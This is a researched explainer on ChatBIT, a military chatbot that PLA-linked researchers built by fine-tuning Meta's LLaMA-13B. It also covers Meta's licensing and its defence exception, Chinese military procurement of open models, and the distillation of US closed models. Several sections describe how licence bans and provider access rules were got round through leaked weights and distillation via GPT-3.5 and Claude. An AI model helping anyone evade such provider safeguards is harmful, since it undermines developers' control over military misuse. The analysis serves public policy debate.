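# ChatBIT, Llama and the national-security argument against open-weight AI models

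## The Reuters report and Meta's response

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had built a chatbot for military questions from Llama, a family of language models that the American company Meta lets people download for free. The researchers trained one version, Llama 13B, further on military dialogues and named the result ChatBIT. The Reuters article, Pomfret and Pang's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, drew on a paper that six Chinese researchers had published that June. Some of the six worked at two institutes of the Academy of Military Science (AMS), the PLA's leading research body, and others at the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University. They described a tool for gathering and processing intelligence, and hoped to extend it later to strategic planning, simulation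 training and command decisions.

Reuters had also found similar Chinese papers. Two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, which the United States has designated as tied to the PLA, had used Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic jamming from aircraft. Another paper described Llama as an aid to "intelligence policing", processing large amounts of data to support police decisions. Sunny Cheung, who studies Chinese military technology at the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, told Reuters that this was the first substantial evidence that PLA experts were systematically trying to exploit open models. William Hannas of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology saw no way to keep China out, because its best scientists collaborate too closely with America's.

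Members of Congress responded to the story immediately. *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) reports that the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party publicly noted it. Michael McCaul, then the Republican chair of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, cited the story as a reason to pass the ENFORCE Act, a bill to bring AI under export controls.

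### Weights, licences and the 2023 leak

A trained language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a program has the model repeatedly predict the next word in a vast amount of text and adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. The "13B" in Llama 13B means that it has about 13 billion weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it.

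The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, while the developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers and sells access through a website or a programming interface, so it can monitor the traffic and cut off a customer. Meta prefers the term "open source" for its models. Meyer notes that many programmers dispute this term because Meta does not disclose its training data and restricts what people may do with the models. Brookings, the Washington think tank, makes a similar distinction, saying that users of an open-weight model get the finished weights without the full account of how the developer arrived at them.

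Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small, specialised dataset. It costs little because the developer has already paid for the original training. Meta trained even the smallest of its first Llama models on a trillion tokens (pieces of words), according to *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), and recommended the smaller models partly because other people could retrain them easily. A research group that could not afford the original training can therefore start from the general model, called the base model, and teach it the vocabulary and conventions of one field.

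Meta announced the first Llama on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It initially offered the weights only to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories, and decided on applications case by case. Its *LLaMA License Agreement* allowed only non-commercial research. The license prohibited use for "military purposes" or surveillance and barred transfers to anyone on a US government list of restricted parties.

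The controls failed almost immediately. Someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread across file-sharing networks, CyberScoop reported. Meta conceded that some people had tried to get around its approval process but defended its release strategy. In June 2023 the senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asking how the company had assessed the risks. In their letter, which the Office of Senator Josh Hawley published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they wrote that the model leaked "within days of the announcement". The senators granted that open models help researchers find flaws, but worried that bad actors will always have a model once its weights are out, whereas the developer of a centralised model can respond to abuse as it appears. They listed spammers, fraudsters and cybercriminals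 as likely abusers but did not mention foreign armies.

Meta dropped the application process with Llama 2, which it announced on 18 July 2023 as free for research and commercial use (Meta, 2023). Instead of vetting users, Meta set terms for them. Its *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* required them to follow a separate acceptable use policy. In the passage relevant to ChatBIT, under a heading on activities that risk death or bodily harm, the *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and to anything covered by US arms-export regulations.

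Reuters first identified ChatBIT's base model as Llama 2 13B and later as an earlier Llama 13B model. Either way, Meta's terms prohibited military use.

However, Meta has little ability to enforce its prohibitions. Once somebody has downloaded a Llama model, Meta has no access to their prompts or the model's outputs, as it acknowledges in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. It can learn of a violation only if the user makes it public, which is how ChatBIT came to light. A user who breaks the first Llama licence automatically loses the legal right to use the model, but the downloaded file still works. The same licence sends disputes to the courts of San Mateo County, California, which a PLA institute has little reason to fear.

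### What Reuters could not confirm, and what Meta replied

Reuters was more cautious than the politicians who cited its report. It could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities or computing power. The Chinese researchers had ranked the model above some rivals without defining performance, and had not said whether it was in service. China's Defence Ministry, the researchers and their institutions did not respond to Reuters. The evidence showed that people at PLA institutes had fine-tuned a Llama model and written a paper about it, but not that a Chinese officer had ever used the model.

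John Supple, a Pentagon spokesman, said only that open-source models had benefits and drawbacks and that the department would keep monitoring competitors' capabilities. He did not call for restrictions on the models.

In one of Meta's two answers, Molly Montgomery, its director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". This is accurate, but in saying it Meta conceded the critics' point, because the policy was already in place and the researchers used Llama anyway.

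Meta's second response came from a spokesperson and appears in a later version of the Reuters report, carried by Pakistan Today. The spokesperson said the "alleged role of a single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant when China was already investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI. Meyer printed a longer version of the statement, in which the spokesperson also claimed that Chinese companies were releasing open models as fast as American companies, or faster. Meta gave no breakdown of the trillion-dollar figure, and even if it is right, total spending has little bearing on whether a particular institute benefited from a particular model. The remark about Chinese open models is the stronger part of the reply, because an institute that already has a good Chinese model loses little if Meta withholds Llama. Meta did not say whether a good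 Chinese model was available when the ChatBIT team started work.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 military dialogue records used to fine-tune ChatBIT "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is unfair because those trillions go into training a base model, and ChatBIT had inherited the benefit of that training from Llama. Fine-tuning normally uses small datasets. The size of the dataset may well be a reason to doubt that ChatBIT was any good, but it also illustrates the critics' fear that a released model spares whoever adapts it most of the training work.

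### The exception of 4 November 2024

Three days after the report, Meta announced that American government agencies, including those working on defence and national security, and their contractors could use Llama. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, made the case for this in a blog post, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI and Strengthen Global Security* (Clegg, 2024). He named fourteen partner companies, which included the defence contractors Lockheed Martin, Leidos, Booz Allen and Anduril; the data and AI software companies Palantir, Scale AI, Databricks and Snowflake; the computing service providers Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and IBM; and the consultancies Deloitte and Accenture Federal Services.

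Most of the uses Clegg described were non-combat. Oracle was building a tool on Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults sooner. Lockheed Martin had put Llama into its "AI Factory" to write code, analyse data and improve business processes. Lockheed Martin (2024) added that more than 40,000 of its American employees were using one of the resulting tools, a text system that runs on the company's own premises.

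Scale AI's work resembled ChatBIT much more closely. Its *Defense Llama* (2024) describes a version of Llama 3 that the company had fine-tuned for planning military or intelligence operations and studying adversaries' weaknesses, and that it offered only inside controlled government systems. Meyer remarked that the Chinese researchers had done without permission roughly what Meta was now letting American contractors do.

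Meta made the exception by giving permission, without changing its published rules. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) reported that the company had "granted approval" for uses that its policy forbade. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* still banned military use the following year, and Meta invites government agencies in its FAQ to write in and ask about prohibited uses they have in mind. Because Meta could not enforce the ban, it restrained only those who respect licences, and a large American contractor with lawyers is far more likely to do that than a PLA laboratory. Before the exception, a rule that applied equally to both armies therefore restricted the American one more in practice.

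Clegg's broader argument was that it was in America's interest for the world to build on American models. He expected open models to converge on a single worldwide standard, as happened with the operating systems Linux and Android, whether or not the United States took part. That standard would then underpin manufacturing, finance and public infrastructure in many countries. He wrote that China and other competitors understood this and were investing heavily in their own open models.

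Clegg's argument is about influence and does not answer the complaint about ChatBIT. A standard is valuable because nearly everyone adopts it, and that includes Chinese military institutes. Someone who accepts his reasoning has to treat their use of Llama as a downside of the strategy and then ask how serious it is. Clegg did not estimate this, and he did not mention ChatBIT in his post. Meta also had its own interests. Meyer counted "open source" thirteen times in the body of the post and read the post partly as an effort to win acceptance for Meta's version of openness, when the organizations that oversee the term had just published definitions that Llama did not meet.

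### Whether the announcement was a reaction

Meta was already promoting Llama to the US government before the Reuters story appeared on Friday, so the substance of its announcement the following Monday was probably not damage control. On 30 October, two days before Reuters published, Zuckerberg told investors on Meta's *Third Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024) that the company was "working with the public sector to adopt Llama across the US government". He didn't mention the military in that passage, but Scale AI was already preparing a version for national security users. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils 'Defense Llama' large language model for national security users* (2024) reports that the company had spent "the last year" configuring the model, and that officials were already trying it out on classified networks by 4 November. Getting software onto a classified network takes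 longer than a weekend, so Meta had presumably given Scale AI permission privately, well before it told the public.

Meyer reached the same view for a simpler reason, which was that fourteen partnerships are a lot to assemble in a couple of days. That reasoning is a little hasty, because Meta had more warning than the dates suggest. The first version of the Reuters story includes Montgomery's interview, so the company knew before 1 November that the story was coming. It could have brought the announcement forward or sharpened the passages on China, but no public evidence settles whether it did. Although the programme was older than the story, Meyer thought the post was partly an answer to the kind of alarm that the story set off.

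### The exception since 2025

Clegg had mentioned America's "closest allies" without naming any. His successor, Kaplan (2025), listed them that September in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*. Kaplan wrote that since late 2024 Meta had also allowed national security uses in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which with the United States make up the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. Meta was now adding Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Italy, and NATO and European Union institutions, and might add more countries in consultation with Washington. Kaplan also mentioned a pilot project with the US Army's Combined Arms Support Command that used AI and augmented reality to speed up routine repairs. Also in September, GSA (2025), the agency that handles much of the federal government's purchasing, made an arrangement with Meta that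 opened Llama to every federal department. Meta (2025) said it had "dozens" of industry partners in American military and intelligence work.

Kaplan prefers Llama because a government can download the model and run it without sending sensitive data through another company, fine-tune it on secret material, and install a specialised version on a device in the field. These advantages are relevant to the ChatBIT case because they come from having the weights, and so apply to any army that has them.

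Llama has since lost ground. Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, was a disappointment, and few people could use the model that followed a year later, Muse Spark, outside Meta's own products (Fortune, 2026). In August 2026 Llama 4 was still the newest Llama in Meta's documentation. That same month the Pentagon added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to its department-wide AI portal, which already had Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The American military may still be using Llama, because contractors who built on it hold their own copies of the weights and can keep running them whatever Meta releases next.

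## What the ChatBIT paper measured

Reuters based its account of ChatBIT on *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (2024), a seven-page article by Zhang, Li and colleagues in the Chinese defence journal *National Defense Technology*. They wanted to help analysts with open-source intelligence, which is intelligence work on public material such as news reports and websites and is unrelated to open-source software. They wrote that analysts could not use existing language models directly for this work because the models hallucinate, or produce false statements that read like true ones. They developed ChatBIT to try to fix this problem.

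Four of the six authors work at universities. The lead author, Zhang Huaping, is at the Beijing Institute of Technology with Li Chunjin and Li Yugang, and Wei Shunping is at Minzu University. The other two are at the Academy of Military Science (AMS), Geng Guotong in its Military Science Information Research Center and Li Weiwei in its National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology. The only grant listed in the paper came from the Beijing Natural Science Foundation, a civilian funder.

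ChatBIT probably began as a university project. The "BIT" in its name matches the initials of the Beijing Institute of Technology, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), all from the institute's School of Computer Science, reported progress on "our ChatBIT" in *Evaluation on ChatGPT for Chinese Language Understanding* seven months before the military paper came out. Sunny Cheung, the Jamestown Foundation analyst whom Reuters quoted, published a longer analysis the same day as the Reuters story, *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024). It credits the model to researchers from AMS, which overstates the army's role.

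The university group did have ties to the armed forces, though. Beijing Institute of Technology's staff profile, *Huaping Zhang*, lists defence programmes that Zhang has led and a national defence science award from 2022. The Beijing grant isn't strong evidence of civilian purpose either, because it was general. *ChatGPT Performance Evaluation on Chinese Language and Risk Measures* (Zhang, Li and Li, 2023), which compared ChatGPT with Chinese models, had already been partly paid for by the same grant.

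That comparison helps explain the group's concern about hallucination. ChatGPT often made factual errors when answering Chinese questions from memory. On one set, it got about 16% right, compared with 24% for ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. When the researchers asked ChatGPT about Zhang himself, it described a nanomaterials specialist at a different university.

### How the team trained and tested the model

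Zhang and colleagues collected about 100,000 dialogue records for a military dataset and fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on it. They probably used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), since Cheung cites their paper when describing it. In LoRA, the programmer leaves the model's original weights alone and trains a small set of extra numbers that adjust its responses, which takes far less computing power than retraining the whole model. Cheung also writes that some Chinese researchers build datasets from classified documents and use feedback from military personnel, but the source for that is an article on policing, and Zhang and colleagues say their own data came from the internet.

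ChatBIT's 100,000 training records seem to have been a normal number for fine-tuning, although Joelle Pineau of Meta doubted that they could achieve much. The team compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a chatbot made by researchers mostly from American universities. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes how they fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that people had had with ChatGPT and shared online. The training took a day on eight graphics processors and cost about $300. Unless ChatBIT's records were much longer, a university laboratory could easily have afforded to train it.

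To test ChatBIT, the team compared its answers to military questions with Vicuna's, using four automatic scores. Each score measures how far the wording of a model's answer overlaps with a reference answer that the testers treat as correct. ChatBIT came out ahead on all four:

| Score | What it counts | ChatBIT's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Words and short phrases in the answer that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for very short answers | 2.39 |
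| ROUGE-1 | Single words that the answer and the reference share | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-2 | Pairs of neighbouring words that they share | 2.26 |
| ROUGE-L | The longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed | 1.59 |

Suppose the reference answer is "The laboratory develops drone technology" and a model wrongly answers "The laboratory develops missile technology". Four of the five words match, so the model scores 80 out of 100 on the simplest form of ROUGE-1. Two of the four word pairs match, so it scores 50 on ROUGE-2. A correct answer, such as "It works on unmanned aircraft", would score zero on both. Researchers normally use BLEU to grade translations and ROUGE to grade summaries, where a good result has to stay fairly close to a known text, but a correct answer to a factual question can take many forms.

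The scores therefore do not measure hallucination, the problem the team set out to solve. Measuring it requires counting the false statements in the answers. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless concluded from the scores that ChatBIT gives "more accurate and reliable information". The size of the lead is also hard to interpret because the researchers give only the differences in their abstract. Two points would be a big improvement on a score of 5 but a small one on a score of 40.

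ChatBIT was also likely to outscore Vicuna because it had just been fine-tuned on 100,000 military dialogues, while Vicuna had no training aimed at military questions. Fine-tuning teaches a model the usual length, tone and stock phrases of the answers in its dataset. If the reference answers had the same style, this would raise ChatBIT's scores even if it had learned no facts. Cheung reports that Chinese researchers thought Llama had too little Chinese in its training data, so if the test was in Chinese, further training on almost any Chinese text might also have raised ChatBIT's scores.

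Comparing ChatBIT with a Chinese model that the team had fine-tuned on the same records would have been a harder test. It would also have shown whether the researchers gained anything by starting from Llama. The comparison with Vicuna cannot show this, because Vicuna is also a fine-tuned Llama.

Cheung describes two of the questions. One was about the United States Army Research Laboratory. ChatBIT correctly described the laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna gave a wrong answer. The other was about "combat power contribution rate and combat effectiveness correlation", which are measures for evaluating weapons systems. ChatBIT explained them at length and Vicuna only superficially. According to Cheung, the researchers argued that this performance showed ChatBIT was ready for military question answering, situational analysis and operational support. The examples support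 at most the claim about question answering, because both questions cover background that an analyst could look up. Researchers also tend to print the examples in which their own model does well.

### The 90% claim

The 90% figure in news coverage of ChatBIT comes from a test of Vicuna in March 2023, more than a year before the ChatBIT paper. Many readers took it to mean that ChatBIT was about 90% as good as OpenAI's best model.

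LMSYS wrote 80 questions in eight categories, including role-playing, coding and rough estimation. They collected answers from five chatbots and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, mark each answer out of ten. In the head-to-head comparison with ChatGPT, Vicuna got 638 points to ChatGPT's 693, or 92% of its total, and LMSYS announced that Vicuna had reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In a footnote to that figure, they called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". They also warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging answers on coding and mathematics.

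Even for Vicuna, the 92% figure is a share of marks and can't be read as a share of ability. In the same test, the original LLaMA-13B, which had not been fine-tuned for conversation, got 513 points to Vicuna's 694. That is 74% of Vicuna's score, although GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer on more than 90% of the questions. A marker that gives most answers at least a middling score makes weak and strong chatbots look closer in ability than they are.

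Other writers then changed the meaning of the number as they repeated it. Cheung wrote that Vicuna had "allegedly" achieved roughly 90% of GPT-4's performance, but that test compared Vicuna with ChatGPT and used GPT-4 as the judge. Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some other models that were "roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's powerful ChatGPT-4". The 90% in their sentence describes the other models, but it is easy to misread as describing ChatBIT. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* applied the figure to ChatBIT itself, which "allegedly performs at around 90%" of the level of OpenAI's model.

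None of these reports cites a test of ChatBIT against GPT-4. Adding ChatBIT's lead over Vicuna to Vicuna's 92% would not give a valid figure, because the two tests used different questions and scoring methods.

### Which Llama the team used

The reports also disagree about the base model. In one version of their story, Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 13B but say Meta released it in February 2023, when only the first Llama was out. The Japan Times (2024) printed "an earlier Llama 2 13B", and Pakistan Today "an earlier Llama 13B". Cheung says the model belongs to Llama 2 but gives two details that fit the first Llama: that it was trained on one trillion tokens, and that Meta's researchers introduced it in a February 2023 paper, which Cheung cites.

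ChatBIT's base model was very probably the first version of Llama. Zhang and colleagues called it "LLaMA-13B", with no "2" and with the capitalization Meta used for that version. They knew which model they had used, so their wording should count for more than the journalists'.

If so, Meta pointed to the wrong document. The acceptable use policy that Molly Montgomery cited is part of the terms for Llama 2 and later models, so the team would have broken the original research licence instead.

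How the team got the weights matters more. Meta vetted applicants for the first Llama, so Zhang's group may have applied as university researchers and been accepted, or they may have used a leaked copy. In the first case Meta's vetting failed, and in the second its controls on distribution did. Either way, Meta had tried to choose who received the weights, which is much closer to what critics of open release want than its later practice was. ChatBIT is therefore an awkward example for those critics, and better evidence that a company can't easily limit a model to selected users once it has sent the weights to many of them.

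The critics can fairly reply that from July 2023 the team could have downloaded Llama 2 without persuading Meta to grant access, so open release would have given them a newer model anyway by the time their paper appeared.

### The other Llama papers

Cheung found Chinese defence researchers who did use Llama 2, and their papers fit the argument against open release better than the ChatBIT paper does. The researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC) whom Reuters had also mentioned combined Llama 2 with reinforcement learning to improve the way an aircraft jams enemy radar. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually learns to prefer the actions that earn more. Llama 2 chose the general settings for the jamming, and the reinforcement learning program adjusted the tactics from moment to moment as the opponent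 manoeuvred.

In a simulation, this combination raised reward scores by about 25 to 31%. This is the most concrete military result in Cheung's article, and unlike the ChatBIT scores, it at least concerns success at a task. But in such an experiment the researchers decide what earns a reward and how the simulated enemy behaves. A 30% higher reward doesn't mean 30% more aircraft would survive, and a real radar operator may react in ways the simulation leaves out.

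Researchers at an institute of NORINCO, a state arms manufacturer under American sanctions, used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to work on computer-generated forces, the simulated units that soldiers face in training exercises or that planners move in war games. Such units are often predictable. The researchers wanted the model to interpret the simulated battlefield and write varied scripts for their behaviour, so that the units would respond to terrain and enemy movements. Cheung gives no measured improvement and says only that the work could improve the PLA's training and operations.

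The policing papers are about office work as much as surveillance. They propose using a Llama-based model to extract the important facts from reports, summarise incidents and sort them by type, which would leave officers more time for emergencies. They also suggest using it to search social media posts, surveillance transcripts and crime records. One paper draws on the experience of the police in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province. Cheung's heading for this material describes the models as "deployed" for predictive policing and electronic warfare, but according to the text below it, the Yueqing police are still studying the techniques and the jamming system has run in a simulation.

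### From published papers to military use

Papers like these are good evidence that people in China's defence research institutions were interested in Llama, had its weights and knew how to adapt them. The researchers would have little reason to invent any of that. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) later judged it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry had used generative models, including foreign ones, to develop intelligence tools.

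In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues do not claim that ChatBIT has had any success in practice, and the passage that Reuters quoted from their paper describes planning, training and command as future uses. *Subject identification of open-source information for defense science and technology frontiers*, published in the same issue of *National Defense Technology*, presents a much simpler program for sorting defence technology news and reports that it has already had some success in practice. In *The impact of multi-modal large language models* (2024), Wu, Guo and Hou, who work at the same AMS information centre as Geng, ChatBIT's fourth author, judged that models able to handle sound and images were still some way from direct use.

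This silence makes it somewhat less likely that ChatBIT was in service in mid-2024, but the authors may not have been free to say so if it was, since an army has good reasons not to publish what it uses.

There is even less evidence of military benefit. Cheung concluded from a word-overlap test, a simulation and several proposals that China's adaptations of Llama "are improving the country's national defense capabilities". That conclusion would need evidence such as intelligence analysts making fewer mistakes with ChatBIT than without it, or pilots jamming radars more successfully in exercises. Cheung also called Llama "a preferred model" for Chinese military and security work. A handful of papers about Llama can't establish a preference, because that depends on how many Chinese military projects chose other models.

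## What surveys of Chinese military documents found

ChatBIT was one project, and its researchers may have had their own reasons for choosing Llama. Since 2025, several teams have read large numbers of Chinese military documents, giving a better idea of which models the PLA's researchers and buyers work with. Researchers describe what they have tried or would like to try in papers and patent applications, and military units list what they want to buy in procurement notices.

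### Recorded Future on military intelligence

For the June 2025 Recorded Future study, Haver collected PLA media articles, papers by PLA staff, patent applications, procurement records and contractors' publicity, mostly from 2023 onward. She concluded that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely used models from Meta, OpenAI and BigScience, an international project that released the open model BLOOM, as well as from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tsinghua University and Zhipu. Recorded Future uses "very likely" as American intelligence agencies do, to mean a probability of about 80 to 95%.

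The patent applicants often mentioned several models for the same job. In December 2024 an AMS team that included Geng Guotong, one of ChatBIT's authors, applied to patent a program that writes Chinese news briefs from English-language websites. They mentioned Llama and BLOOM alongside Alibaba's Qwen and ChatGLM, a family of open models from Zhipu and Tsinghua. An academy of the arms manufacturer NORINCO chose ChatGLM as the base for a model it wanted to train on agents' reports, intercepted signals and satellite data.

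A mention in a patent application is weak evidence of use, though. Another AMS institute listed Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow in its application, but Google DeepMind never released those models to the public.

Haver did not check the technical claims, and she warned that people who develop or sell such tools have reason to exaggerate. Recorded Future sells threat intelligence, so it also gains when customers take such threats seriously. But among hundreds of likely references to generative AI in procurement records, she found only three likely purchases for intelligence work and fifteen possible ones. One of the three likely purchases was a system for spotting outbreaks of infectious disease from internet data. In another, a shipbuilding institute under American export restrictions asked for software with an "OpenAI interface". Haver took this as a sign that the institute wanted OpenAI's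 technology, but it may only have wanted software that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, which many other developers also offer.

### What the PLA asked suppliers for

*China’s Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), drew on a much larger collection of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keywords and an OpenAI model to select these from a larger set, had the model translate them, and then read a large subset themselves.

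PLA units wanted software to recognise submarines in sonar data, work out satellites' orbits, control more than 80 aircraft at once and forecast unrest from news and social media. One unit asked for a deepfake system that could draw on a library of video, audio and images and swap faces in videos. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which the researchers took as a sign that the projects were experiments and prototypes. They found no requests for major weapons systems.

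A language model like Llama would be little use for much of this list, since finding a submarine in sonar data takes a different kind of AI. Chatbots for analysts are therefore only one part of what the PLA wants from AI. The CSET study also contains little about base models. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by technique, and DeepSeek is the only language-model developer they mention in connection with the requests. Even the DeepSeek finding is hard to reconcile with Haver's records, the earliest of which to involve DeepSeek dates from February 2025, after the CSET collection ends. Readers can't check the requests themselves, because Probasco and colleagues left out citations to individual requests, which are sensitive and no longer online. The researchers had no classified documents and could not tell whether any request had led to a working system.

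### DeepSeek and Qwen in military tenders

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of its V3 model in December 2024 and of R1, a model trained to reason step by step, in January 2025. By late May, Haver had counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek in military and defence-industry procurement documents, far more than to Qwen or ChatGLM. Her count includes repeated references to the same documents. A Reuters review, carried by the Taipei Times (2025) in October, found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen.

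Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. The PLA's procurement platform carries about 25,000 new notices a day, so this was a tiny share of its purchasing, and Cheung and Lau called adoption "nascent". Private companies won most of the contracts. PLA writers liked DeepSeek because it needed less computing power and ran on Chinese chips, which reduced dependence on foreign suppliers. But experts at an army artillery academy thought R1 was too large for small drones and complained that V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.

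Two of the CSET researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, later gave examples of more recent PLA requests in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to run "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. The United States does not allow China to buy these chips. In August 2025, a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images.

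The first of those models was probably based on Llama, from the US company Meta, because the only 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had released by then was a version of Llama that it had trained further on answers from R1. A buyer who asks for DeepSeek may therefore be getting Llama, and a researcher who counts brand names in tenders will miss this.

The newest records come from a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published in November. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the purchases. In October 2024, a military buyer wanted Zhipu's models for an office network. In January 2026, another sought servers for a command system that would support work with Qwen and DeepSeek. A May notice listed DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and models from MiniMax, all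 of which had to run on an internal network with no internet connection.

That last condition rules out any closed model. The buyer needed the weights, and could name four Chinese families that supplied them.

The committees' Republican chairmen have a reason to stress military links because they want Washington to restrict Chinese models. They did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Some of their evidence may also overlap with McFaul and Bresnick's. They cite a notice of 10 July for a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", and McFaul and Bresnick quote the same two phrases from a notice that a unit in Anhui province published in March 2025. The two notices may cover different stages of one project.

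### Learning from closed models

A military institute can't download a closed model, but it can collect the model's answers. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a teacher model and trains a student model to give similar answers. The student is usually smaller, and its owner has the weights and can run it anywhere. Developers routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. American companies object when outsiders do it to theirs, and OpenAI's terms forbid using its outputs to build competing models.

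In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung (2026) reviewed dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026. The Jamestown Foundation, where Cheung works, shared the research with Reuters, which checked the papers and added about two dozen military-linked cases. In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reported on the combined set of more than 80 papers and patents.

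Researchers in PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing wanted software to summarise computer code. They considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise code and then trained a domestic model on those summaries. The domestic model could run entirely inside Chinese military networks. According to Cheung, the team found no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision.

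Baptista describes the code that GPT-3.5 processed as sensitive military source code. This is a little puzzling, because the researchers wanted to avoid sending sensitive code to an American company. They may have used harmless code for training and kept the sensitive code for the student model. Either way, they copied one narrow skill from a model that was already old when their paper appeared in 2025, and matching GPT-3.5 at summaries doesn't mean the student matched it at anything else.

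Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from the American company Anthropic, to write example texts. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on those examples and proposed using it to monitor social media and moderate content.

Anthropic told Reuters that it doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China or to firms that Beijing controls, and that it monitors for violations. It added that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards. Like Meta's reply about ChatBIT, this response describes a rule that the researchers got around. Unlike Meta, Anthropic can cut off an account, but it has to detect the violation first, and a request for some example texts looks much like ordinary use.

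Not all of the 80 documents describe copying from American models. In one paper, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model to fit on a drone. In another, an AMS team shrank a target-recognition model for exercises at sea. Baptista mentions no American teacher model in either case. Cheung adds that most of the distillation for public security seems to start from Chinese models. Some of Cheung's footnotes point to the wrong papers. For example, the one for the Claude classifier leads to an article about attacks on military command systems.

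### The dispute over distillation

In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name). *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists the same six. Models from five of these companies appear in the military tenders. If the accusation is right, a PLA unit that downloads DeepSeek gains something from closed American models without contacting an American company.

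China rejects the accusations. It says that Washington is pursuing AI "hegemonism" and that American firms do similar things. Moonshot denied the Trump administration's claim that it had used distillation to build Kimi K3, released in July 2026, and credited its own innovations.

Some of the public evidence of distillation comes from Chinese researchers. Cheung describes a test in which a team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got models to stop giving their usual answers about who made them. Responses from Alibaba's Qwen-Max then identified it as Claude, and responses from DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. These responses suggest distillation, but a model can also pick up such statements from chatbot conversations posted online.

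Sources disagree about how much of China's AI progress distillation explains. The House committees wrote that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the Select Committee in April 2026, called the distillation campaigns serious but argued that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese laboratories had published real innovations. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, took a middle position, arguing that distillation makes China a faster follower. Cheung, who wants action against distillation, wrote that its role is "not decisive". The committees' claim is the hardest to reconcile with the published Chinese research that Chan cites.

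### How far the studies agree

All of these researchers found military institutions using whatever models were available. Llama was one option among several, and Chinese models became a ready substitute. ChatBIT was typical in adapting a general model. The GPT-3.5 and Claude papers show that keeping weights private does not prevent all military use.

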